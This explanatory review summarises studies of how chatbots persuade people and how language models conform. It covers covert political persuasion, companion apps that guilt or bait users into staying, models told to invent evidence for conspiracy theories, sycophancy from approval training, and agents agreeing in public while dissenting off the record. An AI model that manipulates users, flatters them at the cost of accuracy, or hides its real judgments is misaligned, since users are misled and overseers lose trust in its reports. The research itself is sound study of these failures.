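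Tomaino's participants also gave different opinions afterwards, so something more than silence was involved. Without that result, this would look like compliance, because people can write fewer sentences beginning with "but" without agreeing to anything. Thrasymachus stopped arguing with Socrates when he saw no point in it, but that does not mean he was convinced. A company that took fewer objections in its chat logs as agreement would overestimate how many users it had won over.

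The likely explanation is self-persuasion. Tomaino argues that people who defend their position have to think of reasons for it, and so end up holding it more firmly. The students who wrote in favor of higher tuition fees may have moved toward their own essays for the same reason. On this account, people strengthened their original view by arguing for it when they thought they were facing a human, but not when they thought they were facing an AI. The AI's advantage would come from this difference rather than from being more convincing than a human partner. This would also explain why the AI had no advantage in the one-way version, where nobody could argue back.

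If so, the extra persuasion reflects a lack of resistance, but it may still be sincere. A juror who hears only the prosecution can honestly believe that the defendant is guilty. But the belief would be fragile, because the first person to challenge it might bring to mind objections that the chatbot never prompted. In describing the experiments, Tomaino mentions no follow-up that would show whether this happens. Demand effects could also have contributed, since participants who knew they were talking to an AI may have guessed more easily that the experiment was about AI persuasion.

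The two sets of experiments do not necessarily conflict. Boissin's participants thought their partner was an expert, and people may see as little point in arguing with an expert as with a machine. The participants were also discussing claims about events, where a person can quickly run out of replies, whereas most people can defend going for an evening run for as long as they like.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

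All of these experiments put people in conversations meant to change their minds. Outside the laboratory, a chatbot's owner would have to wait for the subject to come up or risk annoying the user by raising it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion under these conditions.

Researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they secretly instructed the chatbot to add a sentence or two about universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional payments to everyone, whenever some of these people discussed topics such as jobs, taxes or poverty. The chatbot argued for the policy with people who opposed it and against it with people who supported it.

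The other participants used the same chatbot without these instructions. At the end of the eight weeks, some of them had one open conversation with another chatbot, which argued against their view of basic income, while everyone else talked about autumn.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect only just distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. To illustrate these effects, Velez and colleagues treated a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month as if it were a ballot. Covert argument would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point, and the open conversation by 21.

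Velez and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. First, the chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income, even though the researchers had chosen a topic connected to everyday worries about money and work. After five weeks it had raised the subject with only a third of the people it was supposed to influence. The researchers then added economic news and suggested questions to the home page, but by the end the chatbot had still never raised the subject with 40 percent of them. Second, when the subject did come up in a conversation, the chatbot typically wrote only 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

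A lack of openings does not fully explain the result. When the researchers estimated the effect on people whom the covert arguments had actually reached, it doubled to only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received over twice as many arguments as those who gave it few, but were no more persuaded. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) also found that people tended to keep their initial convictions after repeated exposure to AI arguments.

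The comparison exaggerates the difference in one respect. Participants in the open conversation answered the questions immediately before it and again within minutes of finishing, while those exposed to the covert arguments had often encountered them weeks before the survey. Timing seemed to matter. The covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had given the chatbot a chance to raise the arguments in the 24 hours before the survey, and 0.059 among those who had done so in the previous seven days. These people may have differed from the rest in other ways, so the figures are only suggestive.

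Before the main experiment, the researchers ran a smaller trial on the same platform, which suggests how much the open conversation's effect would have faded. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented social media favorably to some of them. The favorable presentation moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations at first and by 0.101 three weeks later, so about 60 percent of the effect remained. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income had faded at the same rate, it would have been about 0.22 standard deviations after three weeks, still more than six times the covert effect. Timing therefore probably explains part of the gap, but not most of it.

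Demand effects could also have inflated the larger figure. People in the open conversation were far more likely than those who talked about autumn to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. They knew which side it was arguing for, and they answered the same three questions immediately afterwards. Subtracting 0.13 standard deviations, the average limit on such effects that de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth estimated, would leave 0.23. The covert group was only slightly more likely than the control group to notice any attempt at persuasion. Few of them could have been trying to give an expected answer, so their much smaller effect of 0.034 is a cleaner measure of belief.

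A more forceful chatbot might have had a larger covert effect, but its persuasion would have been easier to notice. Even with this restrained version, participants were a little less willing to keep using the chatbot or recommend it to a friend. They also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which may have made some of them wary.

Velez and colleagues had planned to survey everyone again four weeks later, but canceled because the covert effect was so small. The second survey would have been more informative about the open conversation. If most of that conversation's effect of 0.36 standard deviations had lasted four weeks, it would be hard to attribute it to participants giving the answer the chatbot had just spent several minutes arguing for.

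## Evidence from what people do after talking to chatbots

Most experiments on persuasive chatbots end by asking participants to rate their opinions, which takes little effort. Acting on an opinion usually takes more time, effort or money, so it can be better evidence of belief. Researchers have recently recorded whether people sign petitions, donate money, write posts or send messages after talking to a chatbot. In several of these studies, people's behavior changed much more or much less than their stated opinions did.

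### Signing real petitions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK. Each participant rated their support for a real petition, such as one to protect trees or to make seats in parliament match how people vote. They then chatted for about seven minutes with an AI model instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim. A control group chatted about a neutral topic such as recycling.

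Afterwards, participants could sign the petition. To do so, they had to open a separate page, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organization behind the petition, and click a button. They could give up at any point, and the researchers counted only those who finished.

The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, they also led participants to give the organization an average of 8 pence more from a bonus of between 50 pence and £4. When participants could switch a donation to another charity, the share who left it where it was rose by 11.3 percentage points. Participants also worked slightly harder at a tedious clicking task that raised money for the organization, but this result depended on a single petition about child poverty.

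Opinions changed less. In the second experiment, support for the petition rose by only 0.15 standard deviations.

That experiment also compared eight strategies. In one, the AI gave facts about the issue. In others, it appealed to emotion, helped people plan when and how they would act, or led them through a series of increasingly specific commitments, much like the foot-in-the-door technique. Giving facts was among the most effective strategies for changing attitudes but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. The series of commitments raised it by 20.6 points, planning by 21.2, and a combination of all the strategies by 23.7. In the first experiment, facts changed attitudes more than other approaches did but raised signing by about as much as those approaches.

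Hackenburg and colleagues then asked whether the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. Across the 15 versions in the first experiment, which combined five models with three kinds of instructions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second, it was 0.18. Neither correlation was distinguishable from zero.

### Whether the signers believed in the petitions

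Much of the extra petition signing after people talked to the chatbots seems to have come from people acting on a view they already held, rather than from people signing petitions they didn't believe in. When Hackenburg and colleagues divided participants by their earlier opinions, they found that signing had risen mainly among people who already supported the petition, while attitudes had changed mainly among people who had not. Further checks suggested that a lack of room on the rating scale did not fully explain why supporters' attitudes changed less.

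This would also explain the missing correlation. Suppose two chatbots each talk to 100 people about a petition to protect trees, and half of each group already supports it. The first chatbot gives facts that persuade 10 doubters, who then sign. The second changes nobody's mind but gets 20 supporters to sign who would otherwise have put it off. The chatbot that changed more minds collected fewer signatures, yet everyone who signed believed in the petition.

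Signing a petition can be mere compliance even for someone who supports the cause. A man who wants a fairer voting system but thinks online petitions are a waste of time might sign one because he has just told a chatbot three times that he cares about democracy. Asking for a series of commitments should have been especially good at producing such signatures, but it raised signing by less than five points more than presenting facts did. So pressure to be consistent probably explains only a small part of the effect, unless every version created some of that pressure just by asking people to sign.

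Some participants may also have signed petitions they didn't support. The effect was concentrated among earlier supporters, but it may have occurred among others too. The comparison between these groups was exploratory, so it needs confirming in a new experiment. The most direct evidence of compliance would be a count of people who signed a petition and still rated it unfavorably afterward. Researchers could also count how many signers soon unsubscribed from the organization's emails.

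The correlations are weak evidence because they compare so few versions of the AI. By the usual formula, the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.47 and 0.55 in the first experiment, and between −0.60 and 0.79 in the second. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, so chance variation could easily hide a moderate relationship. The first experiment could detect a strong relationship, since the correlation between how much people said they had learned and how far their attitudes moved was 0.87. However, participants rated both themselves, and a general sense of having been convinced could have raised both ratings.

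All of these correlations are across versions of the AI, not across people. A true correlation of zero would show that someone who wants signatures can't choose the best chatbot by measuring attitudes, but the individuals who signed could still have been convinced.

### Giving money to a charity

The study that compared AI with debaters and canvassers ended with an experiment on donations. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 professional canvassers from a British company that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants chatted by text for about ten minutes with either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

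People who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average than a control group, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The AI persuaded more people to give, and its donors also gave larger amounts. The canvassers may have been at a disadvantage because they had to type.

The AI was instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. This complicates the finding that information changes minds but doesn't produce action. Learning how many children live in poverty gives people a reason to care, but not the reason to donate that they get from learning what 50 pence buys. The petition experiments also included a strategy that gave people a reason to act, and it raised signing by more than general facts about the issue did.

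About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and made the same choice. By then, neither the canvassers nor the AI had a detectable effect. People who had talked to the AI gave 1.4 pence more than those who had talked to a canvasser, but the true difference could be anything from 2.2 pence less to 5.0 pence more. The AI may still have had a small advantage, but most of the original 14.7 pence gap had disappeared. The researchers had not originally planned this follow-up.

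The result does not show that the first donations were insincere. Someone who gave 60 pence to end an awkward conversation would have no reason to give again, but neither would someone who felt they had already done their share. The effect on policy attitudes had mostly faded too, though the researchers typically measured it after ten months. An earlier follow-up would have been a better test of sincerity for both donations and attitudes.

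### Believing a conspiracy theory without posting about it

With petitions, behavior changed more than opinions, but Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with an AI instructed to argue either for or against it. In the last of the study's four experiments, 1,272 people also wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation. Nobody published these posts, but participants rated how likely they would be to share them.

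The experiment gave four AI models permission to invent evidence. The table shows the results when they were told to promote the theory. Belief is scored from 0 to 100, and the last column gives the change in the share of participants who wrote a post supporting the theory and said they would probably share it.

| Model | Change in belief | Change in willingness to post in support |
|---|---|---|
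| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | +8.8 pp |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 points | +8.5 pp |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 points | +4.1 pp |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 points | −20.8 pp |

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored its instructions and argued against the theories, so its results don't show what happens when a chatbot promotes one. With the other three models, people came to believe the theories more, but the changes in what they would post were small enough to be due to chance.

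The two columns use different units, so the smaller numbers for posts don't by themselves show a gap between belief and posting. The conversations in which the AI argued against the theory offer a better comparison. There, the same three models lowered belief by 17 to 25 points, about as much as they had raised it, but willingness to post changed far more than when the AI argued for the theory. Across all four models, the share of people willing to post in support of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2.

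In Costello and colleagues' study, when the AI followed its instructions, arguing against a theory changed posts about three times as much as arguing for it. The overall ratio they report is 28 to one, but it includes conversations in which the AI refused to promote the theory, so the lower ratio is a fairer estimate of how differently people treat belief and posting.

Costello and colleagues suggest that people are careful about sharing claims that might be false because it could damage their reputations. Uncertainty alone may explain much of this caution. Someone whose belief in a theory rises from 50 to 70 now thinks it is probably true, but may want to be surer before telling friends. The hiker could follow directions she thought were probably wrong because a mistake would do her little harm, but a mistaken post about a conspiracy could be embarrassing.

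The experiment also found that people whose belief in the theory did not fall after the AI argued against it still became, on average, less willing to post in support of it. Some may have complied, meaning they still believed the theory but no longer wanted to say so. Others may have learned that there were good arguments against the theory and decided to keep quiet until they could answer them.

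Costello and colleagues argue that demand effects can't explain their results, because a wish to please the researchers should have changed the posts as much as the ratings. But that wish could affect the two differently. A participant might move a slider toward the chatbot's view to be helpful, while assuming that researchers would disapprove of anyone who spread a conspiracy theory. The same participant could then readily agree to post against the theory, expecting everyone to approve. The mock posts also had no real audience, so the experiment measured what people thought they would say in public.

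### Staying after saying goodbye

Companies that sell chatbots may care less about what users believe than about how long they stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studies whether users keep talking after deciding to leave. Companion apps offer AI characters as friends or romantic partners, and many make money from advertising or subscriptions, so longer conversations can be worth more to them.

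The researchers first examined how six of these apps respond to a goodbye. They had the language model GPT-4o play the user and exchange four messages with a character, then sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now." They did this 200 times per app. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4 percent of the replies used emotional tactics to keep the user from leaving, ranging from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies.

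They then tested such replies on 1,161 American adults. Each participant talked for 15 minutes to a chatbot called Jessie and sent one of three ready-made goodbyes. After Jessie replied, they could press a button to end the conversation or continue for up to ten minutes. These are the averages for each kind of reply:

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Seconds spent |
|---|---|---|
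| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 0.2 | 16 |
| Has "one more thing" to say first | 3.6 | 98 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 1.6 | 63 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 1.5 | 55 |
| Asks whether the user is leaving already | 1.0 | 43 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 0.9 | 42 |

Participants also rated how they had felt when they read the reply. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed to hear the "one more thing", and anger helped explain why people in all five groups wrote more, though not why they stayed longer. Enjoyment and guilt did not explain the effect in any group. The result for guilt is surprising because some replies seemed designed to make people feel guilty, but De Freitas and colleagues point out that nobody had known Jessie for more than 15 minutes. Someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year might feel differently. Participants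 also gave their ratings after the extra conversation, which could have changed how they remembered feeling.

The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had sent at least one more message after a manipulative reply. In three quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving. Some were annoyed, and one told the begging version of Jessie, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". But 43 percent replied politely. After repeated pleas, one reassured Jessie and wrote, "You take care of yourself too".

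A company that counted only messages and minutes would record all of these people as more engaged. Many were finding a polite way to leave, like the woman at dinner who told her brother-in-law that she would look into gold. The experiments with desktop computers and smartphones left it unclear whether people are polite to modern chatbots. This behavior is some evidence that they are, but not strong evidence, because saying something kind takes little effort and the conversations came only from people who had chosen to answer.

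In a later experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of "one more thing" worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. The promise made people more curious, but they did not expect to enjoy continuing any more than the control group did.

In the last experiment, people read one of these exchanges and imagined that they were using the app. Those who read replies in which the chatbot begged or grabbed the user's arm were much more inclined to stop using the app than those who read a neutral goodbye. Those who read the "one more thing" reply were not, although they considered it more manipulative than the neutral goodbye. That reply was the most effective at keeping people in the conversation and one of the least likely to drive them away. People may object less to staying when they can attribute it to their own curiosity.

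### Messages that users sent and later disowned

Chatbot users can also tell other people things they don't mean. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the researchers did not read the conversations. Instead, Claude classified them and summarized groups of similar ones.

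Researchers looked for conversations that could disempower users by leading them to believe false things, adopt value judgments that were not their own, or act against their values. In its summary of the research, Anthropic reports a severe risk of false beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, of adopted value judgments in 1 in 2,100, and of actions against the user's values in 1 in 6,000. These figures count conversations where disempowerment could have happened, whether or not it did. For example, a user who asks Claude to make many of their decisions counts as being at severe risk even if every decision suits them.

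The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had occurred. For actions, they found such signs in 0.018 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 5,600. In one group of about 50 cases, users had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, mostly to romantic interests, former partners or relatives. Many said they regretted it. The summary illustrates what they said with phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", which are not exact quotations.

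A person who sends such a message says something they don't feel, but the chatbot didn't pressure them into it. Anthropic emphasizes that users generally asked for the scripts, with questions such as "what should I do?", and accepted them with little objection. In Kelman's account of compliance, the influencer can reward or punish the person, and Claude could do neither. These users seem to have treated Claude's words as good advice from someone who knew better. They may have believed the message when they sent it and stopped believing it when they read the reply.

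Regret is also an unreliable guide to what someone believed earlier. Many of these messages led to arguments, rejection or blocking, and a man whose apology has just gone badly has a good reason to say that the words were not his. If it had gone well, he might have remembered it as exactly what he wanted to say. Sharma and colleagues would then have found no regret, even if he had not meant the apology when he sent it.

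Cases of users coming to believe something false were more common, at 0.048 percent of conversations. One group's summary describes people who adopted elaborate conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed, then canceled subscriptions, ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. Most of them said they still believed the theories and did not express regret. Their belief looks sincere, and their willingness to act on it at some personal loss is better evidence of that than their thanks to Claude.

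Users' ratings followed the same division. In a separate sample of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment received more approval than average, as did those in which users had apparently acted on false beliefs. Approval was below average when users had apparently acted against their values, partly because the researchers identified many of those cases by the user's regret.

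These estimates of harmful cases could be too high or too low. Sharma and colleagues think they are probably too low, because the study examined each conversation separately. A user who regretted a message the next morning might have told a friend, started a new chat or said nothing. The researchers found no confirmed cases of borrowed value judgments, perhaps because people rarely notice that a judgment isn't theirs, let alone tell a chatbot.

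But when something is this rare, a few mistakes by the classifier can also make it look more common than it is. A rate of 0.018 percent is about 270 of the 1.5 million conversations. If Claude had wrongly flagged one conversation in every 10,000, 150 of those 270 would be errors. In the researchers' check, more than 95 percent of Claude's severity ratings were within one level of the human ratings, but the scale had only four levels.

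A transcript also leaves out most of what would distinguish compliance from belief. A user who writes "perfect, I'll send this" may send it, rewrite it in their own words, or close the window and do nothing. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviewing users and following them across several conversations. Interviewers could usefully ask users whether a message sounds like them, and ask before anyone has replied to it.

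## Tests of language models that give way in conversation

If a user tells a language model that its correct answer is wrong, the model may apologize and switch to the user's answer. This is an example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Models that work in groups also switch to other models' answers, which researchers call conformity, as they do with people.

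In *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that gave in more often to one authoritative user also gave in more often to three agents who agreed with each other. Social pressure may not fully explain this pattern, because a model that is less sure of its answers would probably give in more to both.

### What "private" can mean for a model

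After a person agrees, researchers can ask again with no observer present. The nearest equivalent with a model is a private probe. Researchers can either ask the model for an answer that they keep out of the shared conversation, or read its internal activity, the lists of numbers it computes between receiving a text and producing the next word.

Nobody has shown that a model's off-the-record answers or its internal activity are beliefs in the human sense. An off-the-record answer is also text that the model writes in response to a prompt, only a slightly different one. Internal activity may show which ideas the model is using, but people can use an idea without believing it, as a lawyer does with a working premise.

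Questioning a model in private also removes less of the social pressure than giving a person a private questionnaire does. Kelman could test whether his students still held a view when they were no longer thinking about the speaker, because people can forget a speaker and remember the argument. A model usually retains nothing from a conversation unless the text is in its prompt. Deleting the conversation therefore removes the arguments along with the pressure, and the model answers as it did at the start. If researchers leave the conversation in, the model's private answer can still depend on everything the group said.

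In some experiments, the researchers supply the private view. YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, put groups of 20 agents into discussions of workplace rules and other norms, and gave 16 agents in each group reasons to oppose the norm. Across eight models, between 64 and 94 percent of these agents made public remarks that were neutral or supportive. The prompts also told these agents that they wanted to fit in. When YS removed this instruction and the suggestion that everyone else agreed, the figures were still between 52 and 92 percent. But the models could be acting out an assigned role, so we can't infer their own opinions from differences between what they say in public and in private.

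### How often models change their answers

A model may change its answer without any pressure from others. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had five copies of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, answer multiple-choice questions separately, and kept the questions on which the copies disagreed. When asked to reconsider without seeing the others' answers, the copies changed 37 percent of their own. Of the answers they kept, they switched 29 percent to another copy's answer once they could see what the others had chosen.

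After the agents saw the others' choices, 47 percent of answers changed, and without the check an experimenter might have attributed all of these changes to conformity. Fewer than half of them met the stricter test. Conformity was not always harmful. Of the 960 changes that met the test, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 introduced one, and the rest replaced one wrong answer with another.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, dealt with this randomness by asking each question a hundred times. In October 2026 they tested six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on ten sentences with a missing word. They first recorded which words each model supplied by itself. The model then chose from four options, both alone and after reading that other participants had all picked a word it had chosen less often. The table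 shows how much more often the models chose that word when ten others had picked it.

| Word that the others picked | Average increase |
|---|---|
| One that the model had often supplied itself | 49 points |
| A new word, close in meaning to the model's favorite | 30 points |
| A new word, somewhat close in meaning | 24 points |
| A new word, far in meaning | 0 points |

In the first row, the increase ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. One other participant produced an average increase of 22 points, and five had about as much effect as ten.

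The models went along with the group when its answer was defensible and ignored it when it was far-fetched. This is more like a person who can't decide between "relentless" and "ruthless" and lets the others choose than like Asch's experiment, in which the group was plainly wrong. Deferring on such a close choice reduces accuracy only slightly, so the result is weak evidence about whether these models would abandon a clearly correct answer.

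### Separating pressure from evidence

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) asked 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, questions with one right answer. They showed the models the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models adopted it 13.3 percent of the time, or 6.7 percent when asked to reason first.

Soffer and colleagues then told each model that it belonged to Group Blue. The models adopted the seven others' wrong answer 16.4 percent of the time when those others were also in Group Blue, and 4.2 percent of the time when they were in Group Green. A group's color gives no information about whether its members are right about a science question, so models that treated the others' answers purely as evidence would have responded to both groups alike. When the models reasoned before answering, the difference shrank, with rates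 of 8.0 percent for Group Blue and 4.8 percent for Group Green.

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a group should display a banana or an apple in a room, a question with no right answer. They assigned each model a preference for one fruit and told it that several members of the group preferred the other. Four of the six models switched more often when told that everyone would see their vote than when told that the ballot was secret. GPT-5.1 did not, but it switched much more often when told that the vote would count in its performance review.

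To test informational influence, Bito and colleagues told the models that the others had seen the room and recorded its wall color and lighting. This increased switching in five of the six models. The exception, Llama 3.1 8B, had not responded to the social conditions either.

A public ballot gives a voter no new information about fruit, so the first result is hard to explain as a response to evidence. The models learned from text written by people, who are more careful about their votes when the boss is watching, and they may have continued the scene as such text usually does. The result therefore doesn't show that the models feared a bad review.

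Bito and colleagues also compared how the public ballot and the better-informed colleagues changed the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B. A model processes text in a series of stages called layers, and in roughly the first 25 layers the two changes pointed in different directions. This may mean the model has two kinds of conformity, though the two prompts contained different sentences, which would have produced some difference anyway.

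### Agreeing in public and disagreeing off the record

*What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Mohaddes and colleagues, 2026) compared what ten models said publicly and off the record in 750 debates. In each debate, two agents running on the same model discussed whether to promote an employee, endorse a bill or submit a manuscript, and their roles gave them reasons to disagree. At every turn, each agent wrote an off-the-record statement, which the other agent would never see, and a public one. Both statements began with a decision.

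In some debates, the prompt gave one of the agents something to lose by disagreeing, for example because it would later depend on the other's support. The prompt did not tell it to agree. The agent's public and off-the-record decisions differed in 39.9 percent of turns in these debates, compared with 2.8 percent without this addition. The table shows, for six of the ten models, how often the agent agreed with its colleague when the loss would come later.

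| Model | Agreed publicly | Agreed off the record |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.3% | 6.7% |
| GLM-5 | 78.7% | 25.3% |
| Grok 4 | 77.3% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.0% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.7% | 26.7% |

Some agents gave their reasons. In a debate about the promotion, one said off the record that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence", although it still considered the evidence insufficient.

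The gap between the columns resembles the one between Kelman's first two questionnaires, on which some students agreed only when the speaker would see their answers. The promise of confidentiality alone can't have produced the gap, because when the extra context gave the agent more reason to stick to its own position, its two decisions differed in only 0.5 percent of turns. But a story about a junior colleague with a powerful sponsor may itself prompt two different answers, since people in such stories often say one thing in the meeting and another to a friend. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues say they do not treat the off-the-record answers as a readout of belief.

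The percentages are also less precise than they look, because each comes from 75 turns in only three stories. If GPT-5.4 had agreed off the record throughout one story and never in the other two, its figure would have been exactly a third. The companies have since released successors to the GPT, Claude and Gemini versions in the table, including some of the models that Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested, so the differences between companies may have changed.

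### Reading a premise that nobody states

Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked inside the model instead of asking it for a second answer. They used questions that require an unstated intermediate step. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is, for example, a model has to get from the church to Spain and then to Madrid, but the word "Spain" never appears in the conversation. The model first answers alone. Three scripted participants then all say "Rome", the right answer to a different question, and the model answers again.

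Ni and Zou read the model's activity at the moment it began its second answer, using a tool called the Jacobian lens. The lens estimates how the numbers in a given layer tend to affect the model's eventual output, and uses that estimate to rank every entry in the model's vocabulary. Ni and Zou checked how often "Spain" ranked among the top 100 of more than 128,000 entries, then subtracted how often an unrelated country did. A score of 0 means that "Spain" ranked in the top 100 as often as the unrelated country, and the highest possible score is 1.

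These are the results for agents that had given the right answer alone and then switched to the group's:

| Model | Gave in | Score | Score with the agent's first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

In three of the four models, agents that gave in still represented their original premise. The last column is a control. The agent's earlier answer, "Madrid", was still in the transcript during the main test, and the model might have inferred "Spain" from it. When Ni and Zou hid that answer, the premise was still detectable in all four models, so a model can compute "Spain" from the question while outputting "Rome".

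Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8 percent of questions when it could see its first answer and on 89 percent when that answer was hidden. Hiding the first answer also made two of the other models give in more, but Llama gave in less. Writing an answer down first had similarly helped Deutsch and Gerard's students resist giving in.

The scores don't show that the agents believed the answer was Madrid. The question still mentions the Sagrada Familia, and a person who knows where it is would probably think of Spain even while reading out someone else's answer. Agents that gave in also represented the unstated step behind the group's answer. The example is also a little misleading, because three of the four models never gave in on questions about capitals, and most of the evidence comes from questions about where people were born or went to university.

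Ni and Zou artificially strengthened the original premise to test whether it could still influence the answer. At the most effective setting, this made the original answer the most likely one in 41 percent of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19 percent for Qwen3.6-27B. Strengthening an unrelated premise did so in 8 and 9 percent of cases, respectively. Neither change had much effect on Gemma or Llama.

A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. In another test, designed to produce compliance, a coordinator ordered the agents to give a particular answer regardless of what they believed. Nearly all obeyed, but the score was only 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and close to zero for the others. A model following an order may never work out its own answer, so Llama's score of 0.03 doesn't mean the group had persuaded it.

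### Private errors that agents do not voice

In these two studies, agents agreed more in public than their private answers or internal activity suggested. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *Believed but Not Said*. Groups of agents discussed factual questions, such as the city where a painter was born, while a false answer circulated. After each round, the researchers asked every agent for its answer in an exchange the others could not see.

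Across six models, agents publicly endorsed the false claim in 19.7 percent of turns but gave it as their private answer in 51.6 percent. When the claim was not circulating, only 0.6 percent of agents ended up with it. Someone reading only the transcript would have greatly underestimated how far the error had spread.

The private question asked the agents to draw on the discussion, so Huang and colleagues checked whether the agents were just summarizing it. They went back to the same moments and asked for the agents' own view, and the agents kept 86 percent of their false answers.

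Another possible explanation is that the two measurements had different formats. Agents had to answer the private question, but in the chat they could ask a question or change the subject instead. However, agents whose private answer was true rejected the false claim in 62 percent of their turns, while those whose private answer was false endorsed it in only 34 percent. The format can't explain that difference unless models are more likely to object to a claim than to repeat one.

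Agents that endorsed the false claim in public were more likely to adopt it privately. Huang and colleagues looked at agents that held the true answer and spoke first in a round, before anyone else in that round could persuade them. By the end of the round, 27.8 percent of those that had endorsed the false claim also gave it as their private answer, compared with 1.8 percent of those that had rejected it. This resembles the experiments in which people came to believe what they had said, but the agents that endorsed the claim may already have been closer to switching.

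The results probably differ because the studies put agents in different situations. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues gave an agent a reason to please its colleague on a matter of judgment. Huang and colleagues exposed agents to a factual claim they could reject without penalty. The first setup roughly matches the conditions for normative influence and produced mostly public agreement, while the second roughly matches those for informational influence and changed private answers. An experiment that varied both conditions with the same models and questions would be a better test.

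In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents different documents about the same question, so that most could not find the answer alone. In each round, every agent wrote a private estimate and an answer to publish. The groups gained less from discussion when agents withheld their dissent.

### How training on approval can produce sycophancy

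Sycophancy probably comes partly from how companies train chatbots on human approval. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the company adjusts the chatbot to produce answers the reward model scores highly. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, the chatbot learns to agree.

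Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically how a slight preference can become a strong habit. In a simplified version of their model, training changes the odds that the chatbot will agree with a user's mistake as follows:

odds after training = odds before training × (p / (1 − p))^β

Here p is the share of comparisons in which people prefer the agreeing answer to the correcting one, and β is how strongly training pushes the chatbot toward high scores. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a mistake 20 percent of the time before training, and people prefer the agreeing answer in 60 percent of comparisons. After training, the chatbot will agree about 27 percent of the time if β is 1 and about 65 percent if β is 5. But if people prefer the agreeing answer in only 40 percent of comparisons, training with β at 5 reduces agreement to about 3 percent.

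Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for 30 to 40 percent of prompts. Selecting the highest-scoring of several answers made a chatbot more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. Training on approval therefore doesn't always encourage sycophancy, and companies' own reward models may behave differently from the public ones.

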